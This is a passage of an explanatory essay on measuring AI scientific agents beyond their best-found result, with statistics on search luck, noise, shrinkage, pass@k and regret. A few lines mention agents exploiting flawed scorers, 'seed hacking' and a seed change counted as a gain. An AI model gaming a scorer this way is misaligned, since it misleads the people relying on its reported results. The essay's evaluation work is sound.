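# Measuring the real capability of AI scientific agents beyond the best result found

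## How AI scientific agents search, and what a best result is

An AI scientific agent is a system that proposes experiments or programs, runs them, evaluates the outcomes and uses them to decide what to try next, with little human help. In most current agents, a large language model (a neural network trained on text and code) writes the proposals. Such agents have found faster algorithms, better constructions for open problems in mathematics and quicker ways to train other AI models. Their developers usually report only the best-found result, which is the highest score among all the candidates the agent tried.

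The best result is enough for someone who only needs the algorithm. It is a poorer guide to the agent's capability, because the same agent can get a better result with more attempts, better luck, an easier starting point or a flaw in the scoring. This matters to anyone who wants to know how far AI can speed up AI research. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists several sources of evidence on that question and classes two well-known systems, AlphaEvolve and autoresearch, as anecdotes, separate from benchmarks and studies of how much AI speeds people up.

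### The search loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, made this form of search prominent. People supply the starting materials. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied the system to computing on encrypted data, names three of them: instructions for the task, an initial piece of code, and an evaluator. A more general word for the evaluator is scorer, meaning the program or procedure that assigns a score to a candidate. The search then goes round in a loop:

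1. The system draws some earlier programs from a database and builds a prompt from them.
2. A language model reads the prompt and writes a change to the code.
3. The scorer runs the changed program and gives it a score.
4. Correct programs with high scores go back into the database, and the rest drop out.
5. The next prompt draws on the survivors, so later proposals build on earlier ones.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, compares this to natural selection: the language model "mutates" the better programs and the scorer measures fitness. A search that always builds on the best program so far can get stuck, so AlphaEvolve's database also preserves variety, for example by letting separate groups of programs evolve side by side or by keeping good programs of different lengths and complexities.

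Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. It also reported a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. These rates are more informative than most announcements because they include the number of problems attempted as well as the successes. The announcement omits the cost and the number of programs AlphaEvolve tried on each problem.

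It is also hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the people who set up the problems. Google DeepMind wrote that most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that steered the system toward valid solutions. Both accounts can be true if they describe different problems, or if a first attempt takes hours and a good one takes months. But when the setup takes months of expert work, the best result found comes from the agent and the experts together.

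### Autoresearch: one file, five minutes, keep or revert

The same loop is easier to see in a much smaller system. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) gives an agent the code for training a small language model on a single graphics processor (GPU). The agent may edit one file, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training procedure. It makes a change, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improved, reverts it if not, and then tries another. Each attempt therefore builds on a single current version, whereas AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs.

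The score is the loss on a validation set, data kept out of training and used to compare versions of the model. Karpathy expresses it in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of the validation text, so lower is better. The files with the data and the scorer are off limits. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which reused autoresearch as a test task, spelled out what was off limits, including the constant that sets the time limit, and counted a crashed training run as a failed experiment.

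A search's budget is the amount it may use, counted in evaluations, model calls, hours or dollars. Here the five-minute rule allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night. VentureBeat reported that the agent completed 126 experiments in one overnight session and reduced the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that the session took 10.5 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. It says that halving the batch size gave the largest gain and that other changes, including a slightly deeper network, also helped.

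*Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, counts 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements in the chart of another session, which Karpathy published with the code. The last of the 15 is labeled "random seed 42 → 137". A training seed fixes the randomness inside one evaluated experiment, such as the initial values of the network's weights. Changing the seed draws another outcome from the same training recipe without improving it. Under the keep-or-revert rule, a lucky draw counts the same as a better recipe. Seed 137 did not help when a later session tried it again, and Karpathy remarked on how fragile such findings are.

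Users of the repository raised a broader worry, which VentureBeat also reported, that so many experiments against one validation set might "spoil" it because the agent would fit the quirks of that text. The usual protection is a held-out test, which uses data or problems that the agent could not see or score against while searching. The 0.9697 that Karpathy reported is the same validation loss that was used to pick the winning changes, not a held-out result. When another user doubted that the improvement was noticeable, Karpathy replied that the gains were "real and substantial".

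A longer search gave better support for that reply. Karpathy let an agent work for two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat, a compact code base for training language models. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes worth keeping. The changes also sped up the training of a larger model. *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025) has a leaderboard for the time a machine with eight H100 GPUs takes to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, a metric that combines 22 evaluations. With the agent's changes, a 24-layer model did this in 1.80 hours, down from 2.02.

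This check is much closer to a held-out test than anything in the overnight session, because the model was twice as deep and the agent had not used CORE as its score during the search. But it tested only one increase in size, within one code base, so it provides little evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

The changes were modest, and Karpathy did not present them as ground-breaking research. According to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, which paraphrases his post, they included adding a missing multiplier to the attention mechanism, regularizing a component that he had forgotten to regularize, and improving the optimizer's settings. The 11% speed-up is still a real improvement on code that an expert had tuned by hand and thought finished. By comparison, the leaderboard's previous entry, a switch to a different training dataset that a human contributor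 had suggested, cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours.

### Luck in the search and noise in the measurement

Seed 137 and the 20 changes differ in whether the winner would score about as well if measured again. Whether the agent would find an equally good winner if it started over is a separate question. Both involve chance, and some notation helps distinguish them.

During a search, the agent produces candidates x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Each candidate has a true quality q(x), the average score it would get over very many measurements. A single measurement returns s(x) = q(x) + e, where e is an error that varies between measurements. When higher scores are better, the best-found result is the largest s(x) among the candidates.

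Measurement noise is the variation in e. Search luck is the variation in the list of candidates. A language model samples its proposals at random, and an early success changes what it proposes later, so another search from the same starting point would visit different candidates. A run is one independent execution of the whole search. Many papers also call a run a "seed", which is easily confused with the training seed. For example, *Rehearse* (2026) tests methods on Karpathy's training loop with "five seeds each", meaning five complete searches of 100 experiments.

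Karpathy's notes in the repository file *Leaderboard* show how noisy the measurement is. They describe seven trainings with the same command, the one behind the 2.02-hour entry. The CORE scores ranged from 0.25119 to 0.26765, and the threshold for matching GPT-2 is 0.256525, so four trainings passed and three failed. The mean, 0.25714, is about 0.0006 above the threshold, but its standard error is about 0.002, so strictly speaking, the evidence that the older recipe reaches GPT-2 level is thin.

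The evidence for the agent's version is stronger. Karpathy trained it five times and got an average of 0.2690, a margin about twenty times as wide. He could perhaps have shortened the training further, but chose not to because the validation loss, a less noisy measure, was only slightly better than before (0.71808 against 0.71854). Noise in CORE therefore cannot explain the improvement from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

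Those five trainings show that one particular set of 20 changes is good, but they don't measure how much luck affected the search, because the changes all came from a single two-day search. Karpathy ran a second round, which brought the time down to 1.65 hours, but it started from the first round's result and had new instructions to borrow ideas from a related project. It is useful evidence of what the agent can do next, but it doesn't show how much results would vary if the search were repeated from the same starting point.

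Both kinds of chance affected *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a 2026 study by the AI company Prime Intellect. The study collected 153 runs from 18 language models working on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. To guard against measurement noise, the study required an agent claiming a record to train its recipe eight times, on fixed seeds it could not alter, and reach a mean loss below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. A recipe with no real advantage would pass about once in a thousand tries. The public contest has a similar requirement, which Prime Intellect explains as a guard against "seed hacking", and changing the seed from 42 to 137 would not be enough to meet it.

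Fixing the seed does not remove all the noise, because GPUs do not repeat their calculations exactly, but the remaining variation is much smaller. Some agents in the study worked this out for themselves and compared two recipes on the same seed, which let them detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute. There was no such shortcut for search luck. Prime Intellect gives the randomness of the language model over a long and complex task as a second reason for the high variance of its results, and the only way to see that variance is to run the whole search again.

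Some fields have no measurement noise. For example, anyone can check whether a procedure for multiplying matrices uses 48 multiplications. One success settles whether such a procedure exists, however many attempts failed before it. But it does not show how often AlphaEvolve would succeed if it started again, because exact scoring does not remove the luck in the search.

### Questions that a best-found result leaves open

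The first question about a best result is how many attempts produced it, counting both complete runs and the candidates within each run. More attempts raise the expected maximum even when the agent is no better. Such counts are not usually public, but Karpathy's figures of 126 and about 700 are.

Comparisons between agents also often overlook differences in budget. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported scores on 5 of 9 problems. Those scores come from publications, so the two systems may have had very different budgets. CodeEvolve was also compared with two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and came out ahead on 6 of 9 problems. This second result is more informative because the budgets were matched. The size of a lead can also depend on how large the budget is. In *Rehearse*, the full method had cut the loss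 by 8.9% after 30 experiments, compared with 3.3% for the plain loop. After 100 experiments, the figures were 10.7% and 7.1%.

Reliability is how often a run comes close to the best one. Those percentages are averages over five runs, so they give some indication of what a user should expect from the next run. A best result alone does not, because it could come from an agent that succeeds every time or from one that succeeded once in fifty runs.

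Any claim of improvement also needs a baseline, a simpler method or existing solution to compare the agent against. Karpathy's baseline was a hand-tuned recipe, and part of the 11% improvement reflects oversights in it. Kahn reports that some critics saw autoresearch as little more than AutoML, the older practice of automating the choice of model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that those methods were far weaker than a language model that writes arbitrary code. Only a comparison on the same task and budget can settle this. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) also points out that a purpose-built framework around the model, with its fixed experiment cycles or specialised roles, makes it hard to separate the framework's contribution from the agent's own capability.

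Finally, a result may not hold elsewhere. Karpathy warns that autoresearch finds the best model that one machine can train in five minutes, so results from different machines are not comparable. People have nonetheless used the loop in quite different settings. A team at Amazon applied Karpathy's script to book recommendations in early 2026, according to Sina's *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026). Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, let it run overnight on a model for internal company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments. Kahn describes that overnight run but mentions no second run or held-out test.

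## Why the best of many attempts overstates

If the measurement errors e in s(x) = q(x) + e average zero, the score of a candidate chosen in advance is right on average. But picking the candidate with the highest score favours positive errors as well as good candidates, so the winner's score is too high on average.

### How the expected maximum grows

The effect is easiest to see when all the candidates are equally good and only their errors differ. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The largest of n errors then averages σ times a number that depends only on n, which *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates:

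| Attempts | Expected maximum, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 2.75 |

The maximum keeps rising but ever more slowly. It always stays below σ√(2 ln n), which is about 3.0σ for 100 attempts.

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to a training recipe, none of which has any effect, and each measurement has a noise of 0.001. The best change will look about 0.0025 better than the original recipe. Someone who saw only that change might well believe it works, since a single measurement looks this good by chance only about once in 160 times. But the chance that at least one of 100 measurements looks this good is 46%.

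Picard ran nearly this experiment in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*. He trained the same small image classifier 10,000 times, changing only the training seed. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. That 1.82-point range is about what chance predicts, since an approximation in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 7.7 standard deviations, or about 1.8 points, for 10,000 draws. Picard notes that computer vision researchers widely treat a difference of this size as significant. He also points out that people who keep tweaking a model are scanning seeds without meaning to, even if none of the tweaks matters. Karpathy's agent did this directly when it changed its seed from 42 to 137.

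### The optimizer's curse and shrinkage

Real candidates differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in 2006 that its score is still too high on average, and named the effect the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let a be the candidate with the highest score and b the one with the highest true quality. Then s(a) ≥ s(b) and q(a) ≤ q(b), so

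s(a) − q(a) ≥ s(b) − q(b).

The right-hand side is the error of a candidate whose identity does not depend on the measurements, so it averages zero. The left-hand side is the winner's overstatement, which must therefore average at least zero. The proof does not require the errors to be normally distributed or the measurements to be equally noisy.

The overstatement shrinks as the candidates' true values get further apart. With three candidates, it averages 0.85σ if they are equally good, 0.54σ if their true values are spaced one σ apart, and 0.21σ if they are spaced two σ apart. The last two figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, which had printed 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error. The overstatement therefore shrinks more slowly than the original figures suggested. It is likely to be worst late in a search, when the remaining improvements are smaller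 than the noise.

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length, is to combine each score with what one would expect of a typical candidate. Suppose true quality varies among candidates with mean m and standard deviation τ, and both quality and noise are normal. The best estimate of a candidate's quality is then

m + w(s − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

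This is called shrinkage because it pulls the score toward the mean. If the candidates vary as much as the noise does (τ = σ), w is 1/2 and half of the apparent advantage disappears. A change that scored 0.0025 above the average candidate is then probably only 0.00125 above it. In the example of 100 useless changes, τ is zero and the whole advantage disappears.

Shrinkage lowers the winner's estimated quality, but it can change the ranking only if some candidates have noisier scores than others. Take τ = σ and m = 0, and compare a change that scored 0.0030 in one measurement with another that averaged 0.0020 over four. The first score shrinks by half, to 0.0015. Averaging four measurements cuts the noise variance to a quarter, so the second change keeps four fifths of its score, or 0.0016, and now ranks higher.

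Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the distribution of true values. This is a serious difficulty for a one-off business decision, but less so for an agent with a log of hundreds of candidates, which can be used to estimate the variance of the true values, τ². The variance of all the scores is roughly τ² + σ², where σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. Repeated measurements of one candidate give σ², and subtracting it from the variance of all the scores gives an estimate of τ².

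Hu and Tang (2026) tested this kind of correction in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. A language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for a task, such as sorting questions by type, and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of examples. They also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out examples. When they used 16 examples to choose the winner, its real advantage over the other rewrites in its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. Shrinking the measured advantages with a weight estimated from the log brought their average within 0.6 points of the held-out value, compared with 5.0 points without shrinkage. The weight estimated from a single run was imprecise, so the correction works better on average than for any one search.

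The estimate also depends on the mean m. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were better than the version they were meant to replace, so the typical rewrite did harm. Suppose the average rewrite makes a recipe worse by 0.002, and one rewrite scores 0.0025 better than the current version. With w = 1/2, the estimate of its real gain is −0.002 + ½ × 0.0045 = 0.00025, a tenth of the apparent gain.

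### Lucky scores in a keep-or-revert loop

Karpathy's loop measures each change only once and keeps it if it beats the best score so far, beginning with the score of the starting version. If 100 changes are all useless, the expected number that still set a record by chance is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101, or about 4.2. The log would thus show about four improvements, with a total gain of about 2.5σ. The best score in the log never falls, because the loop doesn't measure a kept version again.

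Harmful changes can also be accepted. Suppose a change makes the recipe worse by σ and is compared against a baseline whose score is accurate. It will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the average error is 1.53σ by Hu and Tang's formula, so the change appears to help by about half a σ. Such losses could add up if the loop measured both versions afresh at every step. Hu and Tang prove that when all proposals are harmful by the same small amount, true performance drifts downward even though every accepted change appears to be a gain.

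Keeping the old record as the score to beat limits this drift but makes real improvements harder to accept. If the record is 0.0025 too high and the noise is 0.001, a change that truly adds 0.002 will beat it only 31% of the time. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their data are consistent with it, but they did not isolate it from other causes.

Hu and Tang tested several stricter rules for accepting changes, in a study whose hypotheses they had fixed in advance. Over whole runs, none reliably beat the simple rule of keeping any change that scores better. A rule strict enough to reject lucky changes also rejects many small real improvements. On the question-sorting task, requiring a statistically significant improvement reduced the real gain by 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another.

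Leaving the search unchanged and correcting the reported gain worked better. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 examples the loop had never used took about a tenth of the evaluation budget and removed the average bias. The typical error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. This error is still as large as a typical gain, and detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred examples.

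### Estimating what k attempts would give

A corrected score estimates how good one winner is, but not how good the winner of another search would be. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate questions. It measures a search method by the average performance, on new data, of the results it returns over repeated searches with a given budget. This average accounts for luck in the search as well as measurement noise.

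For tasks that an agent either solves or doesn't, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that succeeds on 2% of independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100). An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts is five times as reliable, but its pass@100 is just under 100%, only 13 points higher. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts.

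The formula applies to one problem at a time. An average success rate of 2% on a benchmark could mean a 2% chance on every problem, which gives a pass@100 of 87%. It could also mean that the agent always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the others, which gives a pass@100 of 2%.

In practice p is unknown and has to come from logged attempts. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, describe a standard estimator. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. If c of n logged attempts succeeded, the estimate is

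1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

which is the share of all groups of k logged attempts that contain at least one success. With 10 attempts, 2 successes and k = 3, there are 120 groups and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate is 53%. Putting p = 2/10 into the earlier formula would give 49%, and that shortcut is too low on average. Walder and Karkhanis also prove that no unbiased estimator exists when k is larger than n. Ten runs cannot give the best of 100 without further assumptions.

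The same counting works for numerical scores. Sort the n runs from worst to best, g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ … ≤ gₙ. Run i is the best of a group of k if the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 runs below it, which can happen in C(i − 1, k − 1) ways. The expected best-of-k is therefore

[C(k − 1, k − 1)·gₖ + C(k, k − 1)·gₖ₊₁ + … + C(n − 1, k − 1)·gₙ] / C(n, k).

Suppose agent A's five runs score 60, 62, 65, 70 and 88, and agent B's score 72, 74, 75, 77 and 78. For k = 3, there are 10 possible groups of three runs. Agent A's 65 is the highest score in 1 group, its 70 in 3 and its 88 in 6, so its estimated best-of-three score is (65 + 3 × 70 + 6 × 88) / 10 = 80.3.

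| k | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 75.4 | 76.7 |
| 3 | 80.3 | 77.4 |
| 5 | 88.0 | 78.0 |

B is the better choice for one or two runs, and A for three or more. The ranking of real search methods can also change with the number of runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) applied this calculation to 40 logged runs of each of three methods. On a data-transfer planning task, the method with the lowest expected score for one run had the highest for forty.

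*Show Your Work* (2019) proposed that papers on language processing report the expected best score for each number of trials. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the original estimator of this score was biased and derived the unbiased one above. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) then found that the unbiased estimator varies the most from sample to sample and more often leads to the wrong choice between two models. It recommends the original estimator, which lets the same run appear in a group more than once and would give agent A 77.5 instead of 80.3 for k = 3.

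However, their test of wrong choices set k equal to the number of trials, n. In that case the unbiased estimate is the highest observed score, so it rests on a single run, like agent A's 88. Keeping k well below n avoids the worst of this problem with either version.

Neither estimator removes measurement noise. If the 88 was partly a lucky measurement, every estimate for agent A is too high. On their one task with a random scorer, Oved and colleagues measured each run's best program again before comparing the methods.

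### Reusing one validation set

The error in a score can have two parts. One comes from the training run and changes each time the agent retrains the model. The other comes from the particular examples in the validation set, and rescoring the same model on them doesn't change it. Retraining the winner with new seeds averages out the first part, but only new data can reveal the second.

Reusing a validation set also lets a searcher use earlier scores to build later candidates, which can inflate the result more than picking the highest score does. Suppose 100 candidates answer 1,000 yes-or-no validation questions at random. Their scores vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the best one scores about 54%. Now suppose the searcher reverses all the answers of each candidate that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of the 100 candidates on every question. Each candidate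 now matches the answer key about 51.3% of the time, and the majority vote scores about 60% on the validation set, though its accuracy on new questions is still 50%.

When k candidates are fixed in advance and scored on n questions, the overstatement grows roughly as √(ln k / n). When the searcher can use the scores to build the next candidate, it can grow much faster, as √(k / n).

Two papers from 2015 proposed ways to limit how much each score reveals about the holdout data. In one method, the reusable holdout, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues have the analyst work on training data and send each question to a procedure that controls access to the holdout data. If the training and holdout answers roughly agree, the procedure returns the training answer. Otherwise it returns the holdout answer with random noise added. The analyst learns little about the holdout data except where the training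 answer is misleading, so the holdout data stay valid for many more questions.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if the entry beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. They proved that the error in the published best score grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of entries. The vote in the example would fail under the Ladder because the searcher could not see which random candidates scored slightly above 50%. An autoresearch agent, by contrast, sees every validation score in full.

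These results apply even to a searcher that deliberately exploits the scores, and an agent proposing plausible changes may inflate them far less. A larger validation set also reduces the inflation. In Hu and Tang's loops, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the loop reused 16 examples, but by only 1 to 5 points when it reused 256.

### When the scorer is exact

This problem does not affect results whose scorer has no error, such as AlphaEvolve's count of 48 multiplications. If e is zero, w is 1, so shrinkage changes nothing and the highest score is the winner's true quality. The same is true of a computer-checked proof, and of packing circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, since anyone can check from the coordinates that the circles fit.

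A scorer that always returns the same number may still not be exact in this sense. A scheduling program may get the same score every time on one set of recorded jobs, but those jobs are still a sample of the ones it will face later. A repeatable scorer can also be wrong. One in Oved and colleagues' study accepted schedules that left out most of the work, and more attempts give an agent more chances to find such a flaw.

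Even with an exact scorer, luck in the search can still make the best of many runs score much higher than an average run. In Oved and colleagues' circle-packing runs, OpenEvolve's expected score was 2.547 for a single run and 2.623 for the best of forty. Another method, EvoX, had an expected score of 2.614 for a single run, nearly as high as OpenEvolve's best of forty.

Two agents can produce the same correct proof at different costs. If each attempt costs $100, an agent that succeeds 2% of the time costs $5,000 per proof on average, and one that succeeds 10% of the time costs $1,000. The difference is visible only in a record that includes the failed attempts.

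## How optimization research compares search methods

Optimization researchers compared search methods that depend on luck long before AI agents existed. An optimization algorithm searches for the best input to a function by trying inputs, often partly at random, and observing their scores. These researchers' measures apply to scientific agents with little change, but two of them can rank the same methods in opposite orders.

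### Regret

Regret is the gap between the best possible score and the score that a search reached. Write s* for the best possible score and ignore measurement noise for the moment. After n candidates,

simple regret = s* − (highest score among the n candidates)

cumulative regret = (s* − s(x₁)) + (s* − s(x₂)) + … + (s* − s(xₙ)).

Suppose s* is 100. A bold method scores 50, 90, 60 and 95 in its four attempts, and a cautious one scores 80, 85, 85 and 90. The bold method has lower simple regret (5 versus 10) but higher cumulative regret (105 versus 60).

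Cumulative regret suits problems in which every trial has consequences, such as choosing treatments for patients. In research, a failed experiment usually uses up only its share of the budget, so simple regret fits better. The two measures can give very different comparisons. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), a language-model agent and a random search both tuned an image classifier and reached almost the same best test accuracy, 0.858 and 0.855. But 60% of the random search's trials scored below 0.15, while none of the agent's did. Those failures don't matter to someone who wants only the final classifier, apart from the evaluations they used up. The random search used 30 evaluations and the agent between 4 and 12.

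Simple regret is often averaged over runs. *MELD* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a team of research agents while they work on a task, defines it as s* minus the expected best score within the budget. One lucky run therefore has little effect on it. Measurement noise can still distort it, and can even lift the highest score above s*, so it is best to measure the winning solution again and use the new score.

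Scores also depend on which candidate counts as the result. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) lets an agent change a training configuration five times and scores the last version instead of the best one. This rewards an agent for recognizing and keeping its improvements. It also penalizes an agent that tries a risky idea in its last experiment, although a real user could go back to the better version.

In most of science, nobody knows the best possible score, s*, so researchers usually substitute the best known score. This doesn't affect the difference in regret between two methods. If one reaches 90 and the other 95, the difference is 5 whatever s* is. But a claim that one method has half the regret of another depends on s*. If s* is 100, the regrets are 10 and 5, and the second is half the first, but if s* is 110, they are 20 and 15, and the second is three quarters of the first. A new record also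 changes every earlier regret, and the method that sets it has negative regret against the old record.

### Best-so-far curves and the area under them

A best-so-far curve shows the best score a method has reached at each point in its budget. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), a guide to assessing numerical optimization algorithms, describes two ways to read it. The fixed-budget approach compares the methods' scores at a chosen budget, which is a vertical line on the plot. The fixed-target approach compares how much budget each method needed to reach a chosen score, which is a horizontal line.

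Some optimization researchers prefer fixed targets because the result has a clear meaning, such as one method being seven times faster than another. A score that is twice as good has no such clear meaning, since the second half of an improvement may be far harder than the first. For example, the fall in validation loss during Karpathy's overnight session does not show how difficult it was to achieve. Fixed budgets are practical, though, because they always produce a number, even when a run would never reach the target, and because many users have a set amount to spend.

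If two methods' performance curves cross, the better method depends on the budget at which they are compared. *Show Your Work* gives an example from language processing in which logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy on a sentiment classification task for up to about 10 trials of different settings, and a neural network was better after that. Someone who compared only the best result of each would have chosen the neural network whatever the budget.

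The area under the curve compresses it into one number. If b(t) is the best score after t evaluations, the average height of the curve over a budget of T is

[b(1) + b(2) + … + b(T)] / T.

This "anytime" score equals s* minus the average simple regret over the budget. It rewards early progress because a gain in the first evaluation counts in every later term. It also depends on T, and a method that starts fast and then stalls looks best when T is small.

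*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti et al., 2026) describes a research system from Sakana AI that produced a clear case of crossing curves. Its task was to design an evolution strategy, an algorithm that samples a population of candidates in each generation and moves its sampling toward the better ones. The baseline was CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy. The system started from a simplified CMA-ES, changed some of its fixed rules and added small neural networks, with 364 learned parameters, to adjust its steps. Switching the networks off leaves the rest of the algorithm intact, so comparing the two versions shows how much the learned part contributes.

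Both versions trained a controller for a simulated four-legged robot using the same eight random seeds. The anytime score in the table is scaled so that the initial policy gets 0 and CMA-ES gets 1.

| Measure | Networks on | Networks off |
|---|---|---|
| Anytime score after 250 generations | 1.603 | 0.897 |
| Anytime score after 2,000 generations | 1.191 | 1.107 |
| Generations to match CMA-ES's final return | 828 | 1,042 |
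| Final return after 2,000 generations | 3,488.5 | 3,709.2 |

Return is the robot's total reward, so higher is better. The learned networks help according to the first three rows and hurt according to the last. The average curves cross at generation 1,216. Even the fixed-target comparison depends on the target, because only the version without the networks reaches an average return of 3,600.

The evidence is stronger for the anytime score than for the final return. The version with the networks had the higher anytime score on all eight seeds, but the system's own write-up compares the two versions' final returns only by their averages. The system's developers note that a higher search score often does not mean a better scientific contribution. Here the search score was the anytime score, so the search favoured designs with a fast start. The system found designs that beat CMA-ES on that score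 with four combinations of language model and software, but the designs from two of those combinations had low final returns.

The eight runs repeat only the evolution strategy, so they show how reliable the design is but not how often the agent would find one as good. According to the write-up, the same eight seeds were also used to choose the design during development, so 1.191 is probably somewhat too high. Lange and colleagues later tested the design with 16 new seeds on eight simulated robots, seven of them new to it. Its final return matched or exceeded that of CMA-ES on six.

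### Expected running time

Comparing methods on a fixed target requires a way to count failed runs. Suppose method A reaches the target in 2 of 10 runs, taking 200 evaluations each time, and its other 8 runs stop unsuccessfully at 1,000. Method B reaches the target in all 10 runs, taking 500 evaluations each time. The best results tie, and A's fastest run is two and a half times as fast as any of B's.

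Expected running time is the cost of restarting a method until it succeeds. The estimate is

(evaluations in all runs, including failures) / (number of successful runs).

For A this is (2 × 200 + 8 × 1,000) / 2 = 4,200 evaluations, and for B it is 5,000 / 10 = 500. B is more than eight times cheaper. The same figure comes from the success rate p, because a user should expect (1 − p)/p failures before a success:

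(average cost of a success) + (1 − p)/p × (average cost of a failure) = 200 + 4 × 1,000 = 4,200.

Much of A's expected running time comes from its stopping rule. If A gave up after 200 evaluations, it would need five attempts on average, or 1,000 evaluations, which is still twice as many as B needs. Hansen and colleagues remark that this sensitivity to stopping rules is a flaw only if stopping is a trivial detail. An agent that can tell early that an approach has failed is more useful in practice, and its expected running time is lower as a result.

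The measure does not account for how long a user waits when several runs can happen at once. With ten machines, A has an 89% chance of reaching the target after 200 evaluations on each machine, while B takes 500. A laboratory in a hurry might therefore choose A and run up to 2,000 evaluations instead of 500.

Two successes are also very little evidence. The 95% confidence interval for A's success rate runs from about 2.5% to 56%, which puts its expected running time between about 1,000 and 39,000 evaluations. B appears to need fewer evaluations even at the favourable end of that range, but a smaller difference between methods could easily be due to chance. Hansen and colleagues give an example in which one method succeeds in 4 of 15 runs and another never succeeds, yet the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Expected running time can't be estimated for a method that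 has no successes. It also can't be estimated when developers publish only the successful run, because the formula includes the evaluations used in failed runs.

Comparisons also depend on how search effort is measured. COCO counts evaluations rather than processor time, which varies with the machine, the programming language and the programmer's skill. This works when evaluations account for most of the cost, but for an AI agent, the language model that writes each proposal may cost more than the test. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, the agent and CMA-ES both scored 0.9317 on one tuning task, the agent with about 13 evaluations and CMA-ES with 50. That is a real saving if each evaluation takes hours of training, but if each takes seconds, the calls to the language model could easily cost more than the 37 evaluations saved.

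### Setting a target when the best score is unknown

COCO's test functions are mathematical formulas with known optima, so its designers can set targets at chosen distances from the best possible score. Moré and Wild (2008), in *Benchmarking Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms*, wanted a rule for expensive simulations, where an accurate optimum may be out of reach. For a quantity that a search should make small, such as a loss, their target is

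f_L + τ(f₀ − f_L),

where f₀ is the starting value, f_L is the lowest value that any of the compared methods found within the budget, and τ is a tolerance. With τ = 0.1, a method must achieve 90% of the best improvement found.

When the target is 90% of the largest loss reduction achieved by any method, at least one method always reaches it, but the target depends on which methods are compared. If the loss starts at 1.00 and the best method reaches 0.90, the target is 0.91. If a new method then reaches 0.80, the target drops to 0.82 and the earlier best method no longer reaches it.

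Hansen and colleagues instead propose choosing a budget first, then setting the target at a score that a reference algorithm takes longer than that budget to reach on average. Any method that reaches the target within the budget has beaten the reference. This suits scientific problems well because nobody needs to know the best possible score, and the reference could be random search or last year's agent. The target stays the same when new methods arrive, though its difficulty depends on how good the reference was.

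### Performance profiles and data profiles

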